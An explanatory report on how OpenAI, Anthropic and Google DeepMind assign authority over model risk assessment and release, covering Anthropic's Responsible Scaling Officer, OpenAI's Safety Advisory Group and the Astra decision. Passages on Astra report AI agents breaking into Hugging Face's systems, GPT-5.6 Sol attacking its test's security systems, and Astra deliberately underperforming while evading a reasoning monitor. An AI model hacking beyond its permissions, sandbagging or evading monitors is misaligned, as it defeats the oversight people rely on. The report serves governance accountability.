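# How frontier AI labs structure senior roles that join technical oversight, policy and public accountability

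## What these roles are and why labs created them

Frontier labs, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models, give a few senior people an unusual mix of duties: judging how dangerous a new model is, advising on or approving its release, and explaining the decision to governments and the public. Their titles and powers vary considerably. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out its safety policy. OpenAI relies on an internal Safety Advisory Group and several department heads, while Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI divide the work in other ways. The arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2023, when both companies first published rules for handling severe risks.

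### The decision to release Astra

OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in August 2026 over a model called Astra. After a few days of internal tests, the company concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out "Critical" cyberattack ability. It published the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

"Critical" is the top grade in OpenAI's safety framework, its published policy for assessing severe risks and deciding whether to train or release a model. A model is graded Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI had graded its earlier models no higher than "High".

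OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) required the company to halt further development in this situation until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework also said that OpenAI expected to update it before any model got that far. OpenAI stopped the internal work on Astra that fell short of new security requirements and continued the rest. Whether that satisfies the requirement to halt depends on whether the new security requirements count as the missing Critical standard, and someone at OpenAI had to decide whether they did. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI would revise the framework.

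OpenAI was also dealing with the aftermath of an earlier hacking test, in which its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that the breach involved the released model GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one that OpenAI has since deactivated, but not Astra. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. The company described "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its new monitoring requires roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

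On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical grade and declared the safeguards sufficient. Some of the evidence was reassuring. In tests that try to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test gave the models a very hard task and the opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

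OpenAI also published evidence that pointed the opposite way when it released the model on September 3. Its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers tell it to. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes tests in which testers told Astra to underperform on purpose and hide it. A monitor reading Astra's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases on one set of questions, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

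The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, but no formula determines whether a 91.5% refusal rate and an 11% detection rate meet that standard. OpenAI released the model widely but at first limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. By contrast, Anthropic had decided in April 2026 against general release of its model Claude Mythos Preview, citing a "large increase in capabilities", and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work.

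### Why one post holds several jobs

The Astra decision took several kinds of work. OpenAI staff had to measure what the model could do, judge what the measurements meant, choose safeguards, and stop the projects that lacked them. They also had to approve the release and deal with the government and the press. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, spoke to the press at a briefing (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

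On paper, OpenAI separates some of these jobs. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the CEO or the CEO's delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Outsiders can't easily tell how this worked for Astra. OpenAI's announcements of August 7, August 18 and September 1 list the company as author and don't identify who made the decision. The system card's chapter on severe risks uses the phrase "we determined".

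Labs seldom explain why they give several of these jobs to the same person, so their reasons must partly be inferred. One is that the evidence needs interpreting. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties, treats a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do and calls the final grading a "holistic judgment". Someone who has not followed the testing is badly placed to make that judgment or to defend it before a regulator. Speed also matters, since OpenAI went from finding to publication overnight. Combining the jobs also saves work, because much the same evidence goes into the system card and the reports that California and the European Union require.

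A single post also gives outsiders a clear person to contact. OpenAI lists the people who may propose changes to its governance framework: the Safety Advisory Group, the Head of Safety Systems, the Head of Preparedness, the Chief Information Security Officer, the Chief Compliance Officer, the General Counsel and executive leadership. A senator's aide or a journalist would struggle to tell which of them is accountable for a release.

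However, combining the jobs creates conflicts of interest. A person who judges a risk and then defends that judgment in public has a reason not to change it. If they also manage government relations or share responsibility for shipping the product, they will tend to see ambiguous evidence as more reassuring than it is.

### What the founders relied on instead

None of the three labs founded with safety as a stated purpose had a post like this at first. Their founders expected their own values and an unusual legal arrangement to do the same job.

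The first of these labs was DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010. Google bought it in January 2014 for between $400 million and $650 million, according to press reports. Safety was a formal condition of the sale, according to TBPN Digest (2026), which summarizes an interview with Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby. Google was to keep the technology out of weapons and accept an independent committee to oversee the deployment of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. Suleyman pushed hardest for the committee, according to a review of Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* on the forum LessWrong.

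DeepMind's leaders later sought a firmer arrangement than a committee. They proposed a partial spinout, or a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they believed no single company should control very powerful AI. Google replied that this made no sense given how much money it had put in, and its parent, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021. Drawing on a Wall Street Journal story, Singh (2021) reported in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. This board would be much less independent than the committee of 2014.

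DeepMind's remaining independence rested largely on Hassabis personally, and in August 2026 he gave up the CEO post to become chair. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over day-to-day control, reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Nolan (2026), in *Google’s DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, found engineers worried that the firewall between DeepMind and its parent was breaking down. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said DeepMind keeps its research autonomy.

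OpenAI's founders, among them Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, set it up as a nonprofit in December 2015 so that it would have no shareholders who could demand a return. In the charter it published in 2018, OpenAI declared that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. It also promised that if another safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. But the charter named no officer to decide when a project was close enough, and left the specifics to case-by-case agreements.

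A group of former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. They included Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice president of research, and Daniela Amodei, who had been its vice president of safety and policy. They made Anthropic a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. This form protects directors who turn down profit for that purpose, but it does much less to force them to, because under Delaware law only shareholders can sue over a failure to balance the two. In 2025, OpenAI turned its own business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit.

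### What changed after 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it found a mass audience within weeks. Until then the leading labs had been fairly cautious about releasing models. Google had assumed that the public would not tolerate a product that made things up, and Hassabis told Mallaby that this assumption was a mistake. According to the *Book review*, Mallaby thinks labs had much less reason to move gradually after the public took to ChatGPT. Hassabis was calling the situation "wartime" in conversation with Mallaby five months later.

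For safety staff, releases became commercial events, with set dates and competitors watching. A research lab loses little by delaying a paper for two months, but OpenAI's delay to Astra held up a flagship product. A lab in that position needs someone with the standing to ask for a delay.

The need for capital pushed labs in the same direction. OpenAI had opened a profit-making arm in 2019 to raise money, starting with $1 billion from Microsoft, and Anthropic later took billions from Amazon and Google. Investors on this scale expect a say, or at least a return, and the founders' arrangements had not faced that pressure before. OpenAI's did in November 2023, when the nonprofit board dismissed Altman and reinstated him within days. The mission survived on paper, and OpenAI's June 2026 policy agenda still opened with the aim that AGI should benefit all of humanity (OpenAI, 2026). According to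 TBPN Digest, Hassabis told Mallaby he felt he was succeeding as an inventor of AI but failing as its steward.

Governments also started asking labs for documents. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and California and the European Union have since written parts of that practice into law. In August 2026 the Trump administration was working on a process for evaluating models before release, but Axios reported that companies still did not know how long a review would take or who would see the models. To answer such requests, a lab needs a record of its tests, a stated reason for going ahead, and a person who can speak for both.

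Labs have responded mainly with safety frameworks. The basic design came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which called it a responsible scaling policy. A lab specifies in advance which abilities would be dangerous, sets thresholds for them, and commits to particular safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI says it has internal oversight so that the public, governments and other companies can trust that it follows its own policy.

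The weakness of these frameworks is that the labs that write them can also rewrite them. Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities outpaced its control over them, but it dropped the commitment in February 2026. It argued, in a passage that Axios quotes, that pausing alone while others continued "could result in a world that is less safe". A related clause allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival, and judges that overall risk does not rise meaningfully. These provisions may well be reasonable, but a great deal depends on who applies them.

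### Six questions for comparing posts

Job titles are a poor guide to who has power over a release, and it is more useful to ask six questions about each role or group. OpenAI's framework contains the answers to most of them for its Safety Advisory Group.

| Question | What it settles | The Safety Advisory Group, under the *Preparedness Framework* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mandate | Which risks and models the post covers | Oversees the framework; for each covered release, assesses the model's abilities and the risk left after safeguards |
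| Reporting line | Who stands above the holder | Makes its recommendations to the CEO or the CEO's delegate |
| Decision right | Whether the holder advises, approves jointly with others, or can block | Advises; leadership can decide without it |
| Budget and staff | Who pays for tests and safeguards | Leadership allocates the resources |
| Removal | Who can end the appointment | Leadership appoints members for one-year terms and picks the chair; the framework has no separate rule on dismissal |
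| Disclosure | What the holder must tell the public | OpenAI records the group's reasoning internally and publishes test results and its reasons for release, with redactions where it sees a need |

The answers have to be read together. A right to block a release means little if the chief executive can replace the holder at any time. An adviser can be harder to ignore if the company must publish the advice. Staff matter as much as formal powers, because a risk officer with nobody to run tests has to rely on the product team's results. OpenAI has dissolved its superalignment, AGI readiness and preparedness teams in turn, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*.

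Most authority over the Safety Advisory Group rests with the chief executive, who receives its advice, funds its work, chooses its members and can act without them. But the board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

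## The officer who signs off on risk at Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) carries out the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and approves its risk assessments jointly with the CEO. At OpenAI, by contrast, a group advises, the chief executive decides and the board can reverse the decision. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took over as RSO in October 2024. The policy identifies the officer only by title, but there is no sign of a later handover, so Kaplan very probably still holds the post in December 2026.

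Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary and deals only with catastrophic risks. It covers four dangers: AI that helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, AI that replaces the rare experts needed to develop new ones, AI that sabotages the organizations relying on it, and AI that automates research, including research on AI itself. This version, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still the newest on Anthropic's policy page on December 2.

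### The six duties

The Responsible Scaling Officer's most important duty is "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions". The officer can, in principle, stop a model by declining to approve it. But the policy doesn't specify which decisions are relevant or set out a step-by-step procedure for approving a single release. Its detailed procedure applies to Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months rather than with each new model. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of a new model if it releases one significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analyzed in public.

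The duty to make "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" may matter nearly as much, because cases can rarely be settled by the thresholds alone. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". As a precaution, it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

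The RSO and the CEO also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The company has issued nine versions of the policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026.

Much of the remaining work is managerial. The officer reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from the filters that block dangerous requests, and a contract could promise such an exemption. The officer also oversees the policy's implementation, including making sure it has enough resources, and handles reports of possible violations. In 2024, Anthropic advertised for a risk manager to track the main threats to meeting its commitments, run "fire drills" to find weak points, and help the RSO brief executives.

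The policy does not specify who appoints the RSO, whom the RSO reports to, who can dismiss the RSO, or what happens if the CEO and the RSO disagree, all of which determine how strong the post is. Since both must approve a Risk Report, either can presumably hold it up. However, a CEO can usually replace a member of staff, so an RSO may not be able to hold out against a determined CEO.

### How a Risk Report gets approved

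A Risk Report is Anthropic's published assessment of the overall risk from its models, with its reasons for going ahead. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and write the draft. They have to describe the tests they ran, the safeguards in place and the risk that remains, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

The chapter on misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) in Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* shows what such a draft looks like. It consists of eight claims. The first three are that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Later claims concern whether safeguards would contain any harm from misalignment. The experts also listed ways they could be wrong, for instance if models recognize tests more often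 than Anthropic believes.

Anthropic then collects criticism of the draft. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, gave this job to "separate internal reviewers". The current version only requires the company to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback", and doesn't require the critics to be separate from the people who wrote the draft. The change appears to date from April, when Anthropic's changelog listed a revision to "how we use internal feedback" and described that month's changes as mostly clarifications. Anthropic's website announcement explained two other changes but didn't mention this one. The August report also contains a review of the misalignment chapter by Claude, Anthropic's own AI. Claude is hardly an independent reviewer, because it might be misaligned and the chapter argues that it isn't.

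The report, the internal feedback and any outside comments then go to the CEO and the RSO, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for plans to develop or release models. They have to send the report to the board and the LTBT only after approving it, along with their decisions and the internal feedback. In an ordinary case, the directors and trustees therefore learn of the decision after the two executives have made it. But they do see the internal criticism, which makes an objection harder to hide.

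Anthropic publishes the report with redactions and gives the full text to at least 200 employees. Under version 3.0, everyone with regular clearance was entitled to the full text. Anthropic narrowed access in July, saying some information had become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. As a result, fewer people can notice if the public version leaves out something important.

In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also gave itself a worse safety rating than in February. It had activated the safeguards that include these filters in May 2025, and the report covers the period to July 15, 2026, so the filters were probably off for these contractors when the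 CEO and RSO approved the first Risk Report in February. The RSO is responsible for overseeing implementation, so the lapse reflects on that post as well as on the company.

The disclosure is evidence that the reports have some value. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had doubted this but conceded the point in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noting that Anthropic had revealed a lot of information it did not have to, "some of it rather alarming".

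### Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold

The nonprofit METR reviewed the August report's section on automated AI research, with access to a private version and other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

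Thresholds for automated research are difficult to apply. Anthropic considers its main one crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress reaches double its normal rate, plausibly because of automation. Doubling is a demanding test because progress compounds. If more computing power and better algorithms each bring a threefold gain in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold (3 × 3). At double the rate, one year would have to bring two years of gains, or 81-fold (9 × 9).

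Anthropic revised this definition on July 8, one week before the cutoff date for the August report. Under the revised text, models have not crossed the threshold if AI tools make research dramatically faster but other factors slow it by the same amount, so that the overall pace of progress stays the same. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and a steady pace is no sign of that. The argument is reasonable, but the policy makes the CEO and RSO responsible for proposing such changes, and within weeks the same two people had to approve a report that applied the new definition.

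Management's decision about whether a model has crossed the main threshold affects how much scrutiny management faces. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of any Risk Report redacted so heavily that readers can't judge its conclusions, but only once it has concluded that the model crossed the threshold. Since April 2026, however, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has been able to request an outside review regardless of that conclusion, so management no longer has sole control over whether one takes place.

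### When the case rests on competitors

The approval procedure changes if Anthropic justifies going ahead by pointing to other companies. Suppose its model could help a well-funded team develop a new biological weapon, and its safeguards would not reliably stop that team. Two competitors already sell models with similar abilities and weaker safeguards. Anthropic's experts conclude that the industry as a whole is creating a high risk, but that their own model would add little to it because the team could use a competitor's. Anthropic calls this kind of argument a marginal risk analysis.

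The experts draft the report as usual, but they must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected the assessment, set out any benefits of continuing, and describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and push for regulation. They can't use the comparison to make the danger look small, since Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the company's own contribution is limited.

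If the comparison plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead, the CEO and RSO cannot approve the report by themselves, and the board and the LTBT must also explicitly approve it. In this example, the trustees could refuse, and Anthropic would then need better safeguards or a better argument.

The extra step makes sense because every lab can make the marginal argument at the same time. If each points to the others, all of them can go ahead with models that none could defend on its own. Executives competing with those labs are badly placed to resist this argument.

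Anthropic must include the extra analysis if it relies even "partly" on the comparison, but it needs the additional approvals only if the comparison's role is "major". The policy does not define "major", and the RSO interprets the policy. An RSO who wanted to avoid those approvals could decide that the comparison had been helpful but not decisive. The board and trustees would still receive the report and could object, but only after the CEO and RSO had acted.

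### Reporting a violation

Staff who believe Anthropic has broken the policy can report it anonymously or under their own names. They can report to the RSO, but Anthropic must also let them report to at least one executive whom the RSO does not manage. In March 2026, Anthropic published an expanded reporting policy that also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

Anthropic must investigate each report promptly, correct any problem it confirms, and keep a record. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. If the company confirms a violation that creates a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly and may choose to tell the public. Anthropic promises to protect anyone who files a report from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety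 concerns in public.

A report about the RSO's own conduct must go to at least one member of the board, so that the officer is not the only judge of it. But the RSP does not require that director to be independent of management. Two of the directors are the CEO, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its planned stock market listing. A report to either of them would offer little reassurance to an employee who believed that the CEO and RSO had together approved a weak assessment.

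Roughly once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could find that the RSO had failed to approve a report but could not fault the RSO's decision to approve one.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted that it had completed one round of tests three days late, that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and that in one area it had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin the policy called for. The company judged that these faults posed minimal risk. It then resolved two of them partly by loosening the rules, extending the interval between tests from three months to six and no longer requiring the specific margin. Both changes may have been sensible,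 since rushed tests are often poor. A procedural review can find faults like these, but it is a weak check if the company can respond to a failure by changing the procedure.

### From a commitment to pause to a choice

In the first version of its policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to appoint an RSO, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, held the post until October 2024. Kaplan then took over while McCandlish remained CTO, the news site AI Productivity reported. Version 2.0 of the policy, published the same month, expanded the officer's duties.

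McCandlish and Kaplan both worked under a rule that, as GovAI describes it, committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) repeated the public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. This gave the RSO a strong position in any argument over a launch, because the officer only had to persuade the CEO that the policy required a pause, not that a pause was wise.

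Version 3.0 removed that rule in February 2026. Besides the concern about less careful competitors, Anthropic (2026) gave several practical reasons in its announcement, including ambiguous test results. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but those tests were not enough to show that they were dangerous. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished.

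The company also cited a political climate hostile to regulation and said it might be unable to build some safeguards alone. It pointed to a RAND report's finding that the highest level of security for AI models is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have kept the rule and defined the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

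These are serious objections to a fixed rule, but critics still saw the change as a breach of faith. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. The argument from ambiguity is also awkward for the RSO. If tests can't settle whether a model is dangerous, the outcome depends more on who interprets them, and version 3.0 left that job with the same two executives.

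The new policy relies more heavily on Anthropic's self-assessment. The company now sets safety goals in a published roadmap and has promised to "openly grade our progress" toward them, but the goals are not binding. Anthropic still commits to delaying a model that crosses the main threshold for automated research under either of two conditions. The first is that Anthropic has a significant lead over all competitors and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is that every competitor at that level has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. Both conditions require strong or clear evidence about other companies, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether they are met.

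Outside those situations, Anthropic can choose whether to pause. It stated in April that it remained free to do so, and in November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Dario Amodei announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he wrote that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". The pause suggests that Anthropic is sometimes willing to hold models back, though under the 2024 policy it could also have been required to do so.

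### A co-founder as judge

McCandlish and Kaplan were both co-founders with senior technical jobs when they held the post. A chief science officer can follow the evidence without relying on someone else's summary, and will notice when a test is too easy or a conclusion is overstated. A co-founder also has the standing to tell the CEO that a model isn't ready, and a compliance manager hired from outside might not.

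The same background creates a conflict of interest. Kaplan helps lead the research whose results he has to judge. If he finds that a model has crossed a threshold, he may delay work that he planned and wants to succeed. This can matter even if he is honest, because the evidence is often ambiguous enough to support either conclusion.

Anthropic bars outside reviewers of its Risk Reports from having a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets no comparable condition for the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who has far more power over the decision.

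According to Anthropic's stock market filing, the company will issue a special share just before the listing to an entity whose initial members are its seven co-founders. The share will carry 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, although the LTBT will generally elect a majority of the board. This arrangement could protect a co-founder serving as RSO from investors who want a faster release. But that RSO would also share control of the company with the CEO, whose judgment the RSO is supposed to check.

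Replacing Kaplan with an outsider might not be an improvement, since an outsider could know less and be easier to ignore. Anthropic could instead keep a senior scientist in the post and reduce the conflict around it by restoring the requirement for separate internal reviewers, letting the board decide cases in which a comparison with competitors plays a major role, and requiring the board's consent to dismiss the RSO.

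## Whom safety leaders report to at OpenAI

OpenAI's safety leaders report to its research management. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, reports to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. Glaese is part of the research organization run by Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Separately, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) sends recommendations about releases to the CEO or the CEO's delegate. Neither arrangement gives a safety leader a veto, whereas Anthropic's CEO needs the Responsible Scaling Officer's approval for a Risk Report.

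### From test results to a release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires staff to test every frontier model before its release. The framework also covers agents that only employees use, if they are a substantial advance, and major changes to existing models, such as letting customers retrain them. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides whether a model is covered when that is unclear.

Staff first run automated tests, having decided in advance which scores would suggest a dangerous level of ability. They want to know the most an attacker could get out of the model, so they test a version that hardly ever refuses and give it the best supporting software available. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in a Capabilities Report.

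The group then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the automated tests are inconclusive, it can ask for a slower investigation, such as human experts trying to draw out dangerous behavior or a study by an outside laboratory. In this example, the group concludes that the model has reached the High level for cybersecurity because it can carry out complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets without help.

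Next, the group needs a Safeguards Report, which covers both how a criminal could misuse the model and how the model could attack a system without anyone asking it to. The report describes how well each safeguard works and estimates the remaining risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The group also considers what other companies have released, since a hacker whom OpenAI turns away may find a similar model elsewhere.

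After reading the report, the group can recommend the release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose better ones or a more limited release. The options listed in the framework don't include simply advising against a release. The group's recommendations are also supposed to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". That is a reasonable aim for a company that releases models often, but it encourages reviewers to look for a version of the launch that can go ahead.

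The CEO or a delegate then makes the final decision, with or without the group's advice. The framework doesn't limit whom the CEO may designate, so the CEO could choose an executive who is also responsible for the research schedule.

The board's Safety and Security Committee has no fixed step in this procedure. In the example, the CEO could approve the hacking model without waiting for the directors, who could later reverse that decision and restrict the model.

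Employees provide a weaker check. Any of them can request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. This would make it hard for an executive who overruled the group to keep that secret within the company.

The SAG also has some influence long before a launch because it approves OpenAI's threat models, which describe how a model could lead to severe harm. These determine what staff test for and where the thresholds lie. The framework currently tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025 and now deals with it mainly through rules for users and for model behavior, so an unusual ability for political manipulation would not by itself trigger the procedure.

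### A procedure that names no testing team

The framework is vague about who runs the tests. OpenAI's first version, from December 2023, set up a dedicated preparedness team as well as the SAG, according to AGORA's policy database entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The current version doesn't mention a preparedness team. It has the SAG oversee the framework with "the safety organization leader" but doesn't specify where that leader sits in the company. OpenAI can therefore break up the testing staff or put them under a different executive without amending the framework.

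OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) depends on the reports it receives. It can ask for more tests and seek independent expert opinions, but the Preparedness Framework doesn't give it its own testing staff. If the people writing a Capabilities Report choose easy tests or play down an odd result, the group may not know what to ask for.

The current version of the framework dates from April 15, 2025, and still appears to be in force. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The company's Frontier Governance Framework, published the same day, refers to an appendix of the 2025 document for details of how OpenAI approves releases. OpenAI promised in August to revise the framework, but two weeks later its announcement about Astra still linked to the 2025 version. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described the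 company's safeguards from training to release. No third version of the framework seems to have appeared by early December.

The framework does require a review at least once a year, but the review need not lead to any changes.

### The head of preparedness

OpenAI formed its preparedness team in 2023 under Aleksander Madry, a professor at MIT. In July 2024 the company reassigned him to research on AI reasoning. Altman announced that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng would take over the team as part of an effort to unify safety work. Weng left OpenAI that November, and Quiñonero Candela moved to other work at the company in 2025.

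In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness to coordinate its tests, threat models and safeguards for severe risks. The job offered base pay of up to $555,000 plus equity. In February 2026, the company appointed Dylan Scandinaro, who came from Anthropic.

Scandinaro ran the team for at most about six months before OpenAI rearranged its work. He was then to focus on the effects of AI that repeatedly improves itself, according to IT之家's *筹备IPO之际，消息称OpenAI已解散旗下风险防范团队* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Financial Times. The report describes him as the team's former head.

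It is less clear whether OpenAI still has a Head of Preparedness. Its governance framework listed the post in May 2026, but when OpenAI described in August who now leads preparedness work, it mentioned leaders for separate risk areas and Jain above them, with no head of preparedness. Most likely the post has lapsed or its duties have passed to Jain, though OpenAI has not announced either.

The work continued despite the frequent changes of leadership. In June 2025, after Madry and Weng had both gone, OpenAI was preparing safeguards for models that were approaching the High threshold in biology. This suggests that testing can continue even when its head changes often. But a new leader needs time to learn which tests are unreliable and to earn the trust of executives whose plans they may have to disrupt, and OpenAI has rarely given anyone in this post much time.

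### The head of safety systems and the July 2026 merger

The head of safety systems has a broader job. Weng held the post until 2024, when she was succeeded by Johannes Heidecke, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes his work as covering alignment, rewards based on written rules for model behavior, and tests for dangerous abilities. Those tests overlapped with the work of the head of preparedness, so OpenAI already had two senior people whose jobs covered the same subject.

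On July 10, 2026, Wired reported that Heidecke was leaving. Chen had told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Glaese, whose title OpenAI expanded to vice president of research and safety. Jain became interim head of safety systems while the company looked for a permanent replacement. In August, a spokesperson called Jain "our head of safety", which may mean that OpenAI had made the appointment permanent, or may just be a shorter title.

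Stan notes that the merger was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research leader. The new element is a vice president, Amelia Glaese, whose title explicitly includes both research and safety. She also briefed the press on Astra's release, so she helps run research, oversees the safety staff and explains the results in public.

Safety could benefit from a senior executive's support. Glaese can move researchers or computing power to a safety problem without negotiating with the head of another department. But Jain is two levels below Chen. If she believes a model is too dangerous to train further, she would ordinarily reach the CEO through two people responsible for research. She could also go through the SAG, but she can be sure of that route only if she is a member or the matter has reached the group, and the framework doesn't identify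 the members.

The merger also coincided with several departures. OpenAI's ethics lead, Chloe Bakalar, and its chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, left around the same time as Heidecke, according to IT之家. OpenAI has therefore lost some of the people best able to compare the new arrangement with the old one.

### Did OpenAI disband the preparedness team?

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, first repeated the account and then added a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

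The two sides do agree that senior staff lead the work in specific areas. The Financial Times reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI likewise said it had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. OpenAI had not previously named the executive in charge of this work. There was no sign that anyone had lost a job.

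OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether a preparedness team still exists, but both could be right. OpenAI could mean that the same people still do the same work and answer to one leader, while the Financial Times could mean that they no longer form a unit with its own head. Organization charts from before and after July would probably settle the matter, but OpenAI has not published any.

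Having someone with the time and authority to look across all the risks matters more than the label. Before the change, Scandinaro's only responsibility was severe risk. Now Jain is the lowest-ranking person known to cover all three areas, and is also responsible for the rest of OpenAI's safety work.

Separate leaders make sense because testing whether a model can help someone grow a dangerous virus takes very different skills from testing whether it can hack into a bank. A specialist is more likely to notice that a test is unrealistic, and researchers in the field may take the specialist's objections more seriously.

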